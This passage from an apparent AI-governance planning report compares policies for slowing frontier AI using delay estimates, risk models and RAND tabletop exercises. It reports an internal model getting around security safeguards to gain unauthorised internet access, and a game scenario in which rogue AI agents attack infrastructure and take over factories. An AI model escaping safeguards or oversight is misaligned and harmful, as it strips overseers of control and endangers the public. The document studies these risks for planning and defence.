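The hope of a small, cooperative group of developers has fared worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese companies have challenged them with competitive models that cost much less to develop. Even so, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic announced its own delay in November. But the two companies made these decisions separately, and both have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position.

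The argument that time close to the danger is valuable has held up best. OpenAI learned something from its September incident that it might not have learned from a weaker model. In 2023 this argument was a reason to hurry through the early years so as to have more time later. But if takeoff is now about to begin, it is a reason for developers to slow down, because the next months are the valuable ones.

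OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues for deliberate limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining performance until they can better understand and monitor AI. Both proposals fit the company's old preference for a slow takeoff, but they suggest it no longer expects an early start to produce one. The 2023 argument remains a decent objection to a pause that stops training while chips and algorithms keep improving, though it was always a weak reason to speed up.

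### How far a policy can move the date

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

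The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve algorithms with the models they have. Limits on pretraining also encourage companies to make progress by other means. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and would use the time to find better training methods. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

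Other measures would cause longer delays. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research, with a cap of 15%.

A planner can convert these delays into shifts of probability between the grid's columns. A delay of n months moves the probability assigned to the last n months before a boundary into the next column. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that the milestone has a 2% chance of arriving in each month of 2028 and that the grid has a boundary at the end of that year.

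| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Probability moved past 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.1–0.2 points |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | About 2 points |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months | 7–10 points |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | About 24 points |

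A total shift of 7.5 points was enough to change the winner in the invented score table. On these figures, planners can safely treat timelines as fixed when scoring Anthropic's pretraining delay, but not when scoring a 60–90-day waiting period or the cap.

The estimates aren't independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the group's takeoff model to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found delays of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. They say the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the gap between new and old models grows, the same waiting period will cause a longer delay.

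Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, which seems to conflict with an estimate of two to three days. But the two figures may describe different delays. Anthropic's next model could reach customers six weeks late, at a real commercial cost, while later milestones hardly move because research continued. If continued research recovers nearly all the lost time, though, Anthropic also gives up little of its technical lead. A planner who records a large loss on the polarity axis and a negligible gain on the timelines axis should therefore explain how both could happen.

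### A chip rule aimed at polarity

Export controls mainly affect how far behind the followers are. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. US restrictions already covered shipments to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such arrangements from getting around existing restrictions.

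Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

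Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still closed as much of the gap as before, an extra six months between releases would put Moonshot three months further behind the leaders on average. That could matter a great deal if takeoff lasts less than a year, but very little if it lasts a decade.

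The evidence is thin because it is one company's expectation about a complete loss of access, passed on anonymously within days of the rule taking effect. There are also other causes. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one source blames the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which has a new design and, the company says, matches models about three or four times its size. A planner who assumes that scarce chips will only delay Chinese models would miss this kind of adaptation.

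The rule could speed up AI elsewhere. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. The fall may have had other causes, but chips that Chinese companies can't rent are still available to their competitors. A grid should therefore let the rule shift probability both towards an American lead and slightly towards shorter timelines.

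### Forecasts that change the future

Publishing a forecast can also change the probabilities in a matrix, an effect known as reflexivity. If a forecast gives an early date for transformative AI, investors may pay for more chips, which would bring the technology closer, or governments may decide to slow its development.

Suppose superintelligence would have a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 if nobody forecast it, and every 10 points in a published forecast prompts enough regulation to lower the chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% then lowers the chance to 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after people react to it is 40%, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. A forecast can also raise the chance by attracting investment. If the chance starts at 20% and every 10 points in the forecast raise it by 5, publishing 20% makes it 30%.

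AI forecasters and developers already influence each other. In April, Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier partly because some company researchers he respected kept predicting that automated AI research was close. Researchers who believe this have reason to work on automating research, and an influential forecast that repeats their view may help them get the resources to do it. He also pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Such revenue is evidence of progress and also helps fund further development.

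Forecasts also affect efforts to slow AI down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with proposals for American rules, and Larsen and colleagues cite the group's November forecasts as a reason for urgency. It is hard to tell how much these forecasts contributed to Anthropic's decisions, which also followed months of public pressure and the company's announcement that AI was dramatically speeding up its research.

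A planner who uses someone else's forecast therefore needs to know which policies it already assumes. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume little deliberate slowing, so a planner can use them to weight the scenarios for a goal that doesn't affect the pace of development, but not for a pause.

### Putting the effect into the grid

Planners can partly solve the problem by separating technical facts from things people can change. "Timelines" combines the two. A better axis would be the amount of research still needed, measured in years at the late-2026 pace, with the speed of research treated as part of each policy. If three years of work remain, a policy that halves the speed moves the date from the end of 2029 to the end of 2032, and the planner can see where the delay comes from. Planners can similarly split takeoff speed into a technical fact (how strongly automated research accelerates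 itself) and a decision (how much computing power companies give it).

The grid should also name the decision-maker, because Congress could control things that a single company can't. A waiting period that barely affects timelines when one company adopts it could affect them much more if it were law.

Where a policy's effect on the scenario can't be removed from the axes, each goal needs its own weights. The table uses the invented scores again and keeps the 20-point advantage of long timelines. It assumes that pause readiness shifts 5 percentage points of weight in each row towards long timelines, and that cooperative regulation shifts 4 points towards short timelines.

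| | Chance of short timelines | Average improvement | Effect of the shift itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause readiness** | 40% | 45.5 | +2 | 47.5 |
| **Cooperative regulation** | 58% | 51 | −1.6 | 49.4 |
| **Evaluation capacity** | 50% | 51.3 | 0 | 51.3 |

Few planners could defend a shift of exactly 4 points, so they would do better to publish the smallest shift that changes which policy wins, here about 2.7 points per row for cooperative regulation, and ask critics whether the real effect is likely to be larger.

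For policies that affect a race, planners also have to model how rivals would respond. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American AI would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This answers the common objection that China would use the time to catch up. If an American delay of *D* months slows China by a fraction *k* of that time, the American lead shrinks by (1 − *k*) × *D*. With a nine-month lead and a twelve-month delay, the United States stays ahead as long as *k* is above 25%. A planner who assumes that *k* is zero would expect the United States to fall three months behind.

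Other actors' responses to a policy can have opposing effects. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to competitors, and Amodei denies that this means rushing to build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the good practices spread but argues that a company at the frontier also induces others to race towards superintelligence. A planner who scored Anthropic's strategy only by the safety practices its rivals copied would overlook its effect on how fast those rivals develop AI.

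Lifland's strategy depends on how China responds. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

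Whether a pause is worth trying depends on how likely China is to join and how much is lost if China refuses. Suppose the outcome is worth 60 without a pause, 90 if the United States pauses and China joins, and 40 if the United States pauses and China refuses. The pause is then worth trying if China has more than a 40% chance of joining. If the United States can detect a refusal and resume within weeks, raising the value of that outcome from 40 to 55, the required chance falls to about 14%.

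## Using quantitative models of AI risk to compare interventions

The calculation about China is a small model, because it links a policy, a rival's reaction and an outcome through explicit numbers. Larger models of AI risk link many more quantities in the same way. Their builders have to write down what causes what, a step that planners using a grid can skip. They can also use exact values instead of sorting each future into "short" or "long", so a four-month delay counts even if it doesn't move a future from one category to the other. To test an intervention, they change one quantity, recalculate everything that depends on it, and compare the new result with the original one.

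### Why the benefits of two goals don't simply add up

Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three things: someone builds AI capable of taking over (an 80% chance), that AI is misaligned (40%), and nobody contains it in time (50%). The risk is 80% × 40% × 50% = 16%. Alignment research could lower the second probability to 30%, and better containment could lower the third to 30%.

| Intervention | Calculation | Risk | Saving |
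|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 16% | – |
| Alignment research | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 12% | 4 points |
| Containment | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 9.6% | 6.4 points |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 7.2% | 8.8 points |

The risk reductions from the two interventions add up to 10.4 points when each is assessed alone, but doing both reduces risk by only 8.8. The 1.6-point difference is the risk of catastrophes that either intervention would prevent on its own. Containment reduces risk by 6.4 points if a government does nothing else, but by 4.8 if it has already funded the research. A planner who scores goals separately and adds up the best few scores will therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

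Goals can also reinforce each other. Suppose a regulator blocks a dangerous system only if tests detect the danger (a 50% chance) and the law allows the regulator to delay the release (a 40% chance). It blocks 20% of such systems. Raising the chance of detection to 70% adds 8 percentage points, and raising the chance of legal authority to 60% adds 10, but doing both adds 22. Goals tend to overlap when each can stop the same catastrophe without the other, and to reinforce each other when a safeguard needs both.

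A single chain leaves out other routes to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which can have different causes and need different safeguards, and argues against combining them into one universal risk equation. Suppose misuse adds an independent 10% risk to the 16% from misaligned AI, for a total of 1 − 0.84 × 0.90 = 24.4%. Alignment research cuts the risk from misaligned AI to 12%, but AI that follows instructions more reliably may also be more useful to criminals. If the misuse risk rises to 14% as a result, the total is 24.3%, almost unchanged, although a model of misaligned AI alone would show a reduction of 4 percentage points.

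### Models of the whole path to catastrophe

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has the broadest scope. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe, starting with analogies and general beliefs about AI. These feed into models of how people might build high-level machine intelligence, how quickly it would improve, and whether training would produce mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that pursue goals of their own. The outputs are different kinds of failure, including loss of control. The model lets safety research change the answers to the earlier questions, so a planner could in principle trace how a research programme would affect the risk it is meant to lower.

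The project's first software could take probability estimates, but the map itself was the main contribution. A later article from the project, *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), put numbers on a much simpler structure. It uses six propositions from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

1. People will be able to build AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness by a chosen date.
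2. They will have strong incentives to build it.
3. Aligning it will be hard.
4. Misaligned systems will cause enormous damage once people deploy them.
5. The damage will grow into a takeover.
6. The takeover will destroy or permanently curtail humanity's potential.

The model multiplies the six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier propositions are true. Forethought estimates the value of the future in the same way, by multiplying four probabilities. Carlsmith's own numbers give a risk of about 5%. The median among the experts who reviewed his report was 9.15%, but their estimates varied widely. The article compares these estimates and lets readers enter their own numbers, but it doesn't use the model to rank policies. It also expresses doubt that anyone could credibly base an expected-value calculation on an average of such different opinions.

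The article's output is also easy to misinterpret. Replacing Carlsmith's six numbers with wide ranges lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, which a reader could mistake for evidence that greater uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely. To see why the median fell, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening.

| | Possible risks | Median | Mean |
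|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty (both steps at 50%) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Uncertain, independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 9% | 25% |
| Uncertain, high or low together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 41% |

In the second row the median falls but the mean doesn't, and expected-value calculations use the mean. The third row is a more serious problem for comparing policies. If the facts that make one step likely also make the other likely, the mean risk rises to 41%, and a policy that halves the probability of one step lowers the risk by 20.5 percentage points instead of 12.5. The article's model treats its six inputs as independent, although the modellers say they probably aren't.

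Long chains also combine different situations in one number. In a workshop on the model, participants pointed out that "alignment is hard" could describe a world where careful developers can use aligned AI to defend against a reckless rival's AI, or one where every system is misaligned. Anyone estimating the damage at the fourth step has to average over both. Strengthening defences might help a great deal in the first world and not at all in the second, so a planner should give each world its own branch before testing that intervention.

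Building such models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams that give the probability of each variable for every combination of its direct causes. The system extracts the structure of an argument first, then its probabilities. Meyer applied it to Carlsmith's report and says it cuts weeks of work to minutes. A planner could use networks built from several writers' arguments to check whether a policy helps under all their views. But each network also contains its writer's guesses, and Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary.

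### Models of how fast AI improves

Several other models estimate when AI will reach particular milestones and how quickly it will improve afterwards. They rely on *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) first estimates how much effective compute AGI would need, based on comparisons with the human brain. It then estimates the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. As AI takes over more research, software and hardware improve faster, which closes the gap sooner. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives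 medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The AI Futures Model replaces the brain comparison with a trend in what AI can do. It uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The first of the model's three stages extends this trend until AI can do all of a company's coding, allowing for slower growth in chips and for help from AI itself. The second ends when AI matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself, and progress keeps accelerating only if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more chips arrive.

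The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend with his four-month doubling time, that one judgement makes the forecast date about six months earlier (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6), which is longer than the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day waiting period.

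The 126-day figure can still be useful. A planner comparing policies needs the difference between a run with the policy and a run without it, and an error that moves both dates by six months leaves that difference unchanged. But some errors do change it. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and takeoff speed matters most for a waiting period.

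### Two policies in one equation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizon. He found that changing only the parameter that controls whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially could move the larger model's predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

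In his version, research output is

**(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,**

where *L* is human labour, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *C* is computing power. The exponents *α* and *ζ* say how much more research results from extra labour and extra computing power. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. Better software then raises *f*, which speeds up research again.

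A planner can use this model to compare policies, though METR doesn't. If AI could do 99% of research tasks, a rule reserving a tenth of all tasks for people would lower *f* from 0.99 to 0.9. Another rule might halve the computing power available for research. With *α* at 0.2 and *ζ* at 0.7, which are within METR's ranges, the first rule would cut research output at that moment by 37% and the second by 38%. Both together would cut it by 61%, which is less than the 75% sum of the separate cuts.

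The two rules take effect at different times, although they look equally strong. Halving computing power slows research immediately, but reserving a tenth of tasks has no effect while AI can do only half of them. Their ranking also depends on the exponents.

| | *α* = 0.096, *ζ* = 0.704 | *α* = 0.2, *ζ* = 0.7 | *α* = 0.35, *ζ* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a tenth of tasks for people | 20% cut | 37% cut | 55% cut |
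| Halve computing power | 39% cut | 38% cut | 36% cut |

All three pairs are within METR's ranges. METR found that labour's share of the two exponents has only a modest effect on the forecast date, because labour and computing power are both growing quickly. A parameter can therefore have little effect on the forecast date and still determine which of two policies works better. Planners who use a timelines model to compare policies need to repeat the sensitivity analysis on the difference between the policies' effects, because the published analysis covers only dates.

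Under the same formula, a cap's effect can depend heavily on enforcement. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposed cap with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. With *ζ* at 0.7, cutting this to 15% slows research to about 36% of its previous pace. If the company secretly keeps another 10% of its computing power for capabilities, the pace is about 52%. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their chips, partly to prevent such cheating, so a planner who enters 15% without modelling compliance is assuming that the auditors succeed.

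### An economic model

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, connects AI progress to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. This lets AI do more kinds of work and supplies more digital workers for each kind. Output rises, and society can reinvest part of the extra output in AI. Users can change assumptions, such as how well AI substitutes for people or how costly rapid expansion is, and compare the resulting growth, consumption, investment and automation. They can also assume either that all displaced workers find other tasks or that they all leave the labour force.

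The model is well suited to comparing subsidies or taxes. It already has an option that makes investors ignore some of the wider benefits of research, and Epoch AI says users could easily extend it to cover labour regulation, taxes and subsidies.

*GATE* is much less suited to policies meant to prevent a catastrophe. In the model, a single planner chooses all investment to maximise the present value of consumption, so there are no rival companies that might cut corners to stay ahead. Epoch AI left other market structures for later work. Modelling a pause as a limit on AI investment would show the lost consumption but not the danger avoided. An analyst could use *GATE* to estimate the cost of a pause and another model to estimate the benefit, as long as both use the same length of pause and the same assumptions about AI progress.

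### From a delay to a reduction in risk

The AI Futures Project's models have produced the most direct comparisons of current proposals, including the waiting periods, the cap and Anthropic's six-week delay. Those comparisons are in units of time, so to estimate how much a proposal reduces risk, a planner also has to estimate how much safer each extra month makes the world.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If a year's delay would cut that risk by a tenth, Gould and Bostock's 126 days would lower it by about 1 percentage point. If a year would cut it by 40%, 126 days would lower it by nearly 5 points. The takeoff model can't determine which figure is right, because that depends on what people do with the time. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their cap most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system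 of control. Most of their plan's benefit comes from that second policy, so a score for the cap alone would leave out the main reason to adopt it.

### Running thousands of cases

*Exploratory modelling* uses a model to find out when a policy fails, rather than to predict the most likely future. Analysts choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, run the model for thousands of combinations, and search the results for conditions that the failures share. RAND has used this approach to study water supplies and terrorism insurance.

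The small risk model from the start of this section shows what such a search can find. Call its three factors *a*, *b* and *c*. Alignment research lowers *b* by 0.1, which reduces the risk by 0.1 × *a* × *c*. Containment lowers *c* by 0.2, which reduces the risk by 0.2 × *a* × *b*. Research therefore reduces the risk more only when *c* is more than twice *b*, that is, when misalignment is fairly unlikely but hard to contain. The chance that anyone builds such AI, *a*, affects the size of both reductions but not their ranking, so people don't need to agree on it to choose between these policies.

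If *b* and *c* vary evenly between 0.2 and 1, containment is better in about 86% of cases. That figure depends on the ranges chosen, so, like a count of cells in a grid, it isn't a probability. The condition for containment to be worse, that *c* must exceed 2*b*, doesn't depend on the ranges and is therefore the more useful result.

Many quantitative models of AI already run large numbers of simulations, but usually to make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, for example, draws inputs from probability distributions and reports how often each outcome occurs. Kwa came closer to exploratory modelling when he looked for the conditions under which AI wouldn't automate 99% of AI research until after 2036. He concluded that software improvements would have to both become much harder to find and automate much less work each.

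Using exploratory modelling to test AI governance policies is still largely a proposal. Its advocates want an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of technical and geopolitical futures, which think tanks could adapt to their own policy proposals. Analysts could use existing software to identify the clusters of futures in which a policy fails and prepare a response for each. This would be particularly useful for combinations that a small grid leaves out, such as a blockade of Taiwan during a fast takeoff. But think tanks that shared one base model would also share its mistakes, and running more cases can't reveal a danger that the model doesn't include.

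### How well anyone can check the models

Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models and has too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable they are. They call for outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with events, as analysts do in climate science and macroeconomics. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

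METR thinks it probably isn't feasible to test its simple model on data from earlier years, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025 and that automation is the main effect the model describes. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions mostly hold when the model is simplified. This eases concern about the model's complexity, but it is weak evidence that the conclusions are true, because he based his inputs on educated guesses from other timelines models and conversations with colleagues.

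Defenders of explicit models reply that people who reject them still have to rely on some view of the future, and that others can find and correct mistakes more easily in a written model than in an unwritten one. Davidson's model supports this. When computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, other forecasters could replace those inputs and recalculate the dates, which they couldn't have done if he had only given an estimate of "around 2040".

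However, corrections can be large, and they don't always make a forecast more accurate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's improved model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous one, mainly because of changes to how it modelled automated research and less because of new data. In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, partly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. A government that had tied its policy to either version would have needed to change it within months.

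The MTAIR article *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* offers a more political defence, based on a dispute over what to do with oil platforms off the coast near Santa Barbara. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies had disagreed for decades. A shared model helped them focus on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which California then wrote into law. The account is first-hand, but it comes from people recommending the same kind of approach. The parties also had a known set of platforms and a limited number of things to do with them. AI strategists disagree about whether the central danger exists, so a shared model is more likely to show them where they disagree than to produce a plan nearly all of them accept.

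Planners can at least check a model's intermediate predictions. For example, a prediction of how much Anthropic's 14-day wait will slow research can be tested within a few months. The company could publish its research speed before and after each wait, and outsiders could compare the change with the prediction. Other changes in staff, chips and methods would make the result harder to interpret, but it would still be better evidence about the policy than another simulation from the same model.

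### Political reactions

Most of these models leave out people's reactions to a policy unless the planner enters them by hand. METR's model, for example, assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If a waiting period frightened investors or prompted a rival government to build more data centres, the planner would have to change that figure. *GATE* models how investment responds to expected returns, but not how voters, regulators and foreign governments respond to danger.

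A model that leaves out how people and governments would react can exaggerate a risk as well as a policy's benefits. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns of *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A planner whose baseline assumes that governments do nothing for ten years will credit a new safety law with improvements that another law might have brought anyway.

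Readers of the article disagreed about whether mathematical models could fill this gap. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world after about twenty years of warnings. One reader thought Cowen would want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and thieves, not a list of experts' probabilities. A contributor to the project replied that nobody would estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan with a model of incentives, and proposed using technical models for technical questions and wargames or expert judgement for political ones. Incentives can explain why a company might evade a rule, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular government with incomplete information and a few days to decide would halt its own national project.

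## Testing goals in tabletop games and written scenarios

In a tabletop game, people play ministers, company leaders or rival governments and respond to an invented crisis. Planners can use games to check assumptions behind the scores in a matrix. A planner who gives a pause law a high score in the cell with short timelines and hard alignment, for example, assumes that officials would use the law, that they would know alignment was hard, and that rival states would react as expected. Players may ignore the law, ask for information that nobody has, or find that a rival's move makes the law useless.

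Missing information matters a great deal because officials in a crisis, unlike planners scoring the matrix, have to act without knowing which cell they are in.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises last two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Ten to sixteen people usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The game's crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

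In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs to find the questions that players' recommendations depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans they wished already existed.

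The method is older than the current interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise about a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as it went. Girven, who works on the AGI exercises at RAND, reported in October 2025 that his team had run them 52 times over the past year, using nine crisis scenarios. The runs took more than 1,400 player hours in total, with about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

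### An attack from an unknown source

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

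Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs, which began in spring 2025.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

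In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war that called for military moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in all four runs called for better ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

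Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options. The label fits only in the sense that the steps don't depend on who the attacker is, since players worried about the economic and social effects of emergency measures and wanted estimates of them.

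In the second turn, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wished that a private channel for discussing rogue AI already existed. All four also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed the public's reaction, and people in both disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Players in only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate everything else.

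RAND drew a long list of preparations from these runs, including:

- a team that can analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies
- ways to shut down particular machines, agreed in advance with the companies that make them
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- secure communications
- plans for informing the public and for working with other governments

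Including secure communications was reasonable even though only one group raised the problem. Planners who use games to find gaps need only one player to notice each one, and they can then check it by other means. They need many more runs to predict what governments would usually do.

### When players disagree about what AGI would mean

The Two Moonshots scenario begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has built AI that meets its own threshold for AGI and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Girven says even experienced policymakers struggled with the technical and geopolitical uncertainty in those runs.

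Players often wanted to help American companies by investing capital and relaxing energy rules, and they suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

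The split depended partly on whether players thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Planners who use polarity as an axis answer that question when they define a cell, but these players had to guess. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured action too fast for normal government procedures. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess such an advantage quickly, to follow advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with AI companies.

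These preparations would help whichever side was right, but they might not end the disagreement. Experts could confirm that the AI does everything the company claims and still disagree about whether China could catch up in six months.

### Later exercises

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten runs of a third scenario, Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. Someone accidentally releases a virus that was designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

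RAND's European branch, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, adapted the format for Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some influence over FlowGPT's developer because it has funded the company, but using that influence means admitting a costly mistake. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer can no longer contain the problem.

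This design is unusually useful for building a matrix because it tests an approach in two futures that differ in one important respect. A planner who scored "pressure on the leading developer" only in the first future would have overrated it.

Officials in the European exercises also wanted independent expert evaluations of AI, reviews of how exposed critical systems were, and agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis. Without such thresholds, they spent part of their time debating what kind of event they faced. These measures would still be useful after an open-weight release, although once people have downloaded a model, evaluators can only describe its danger.

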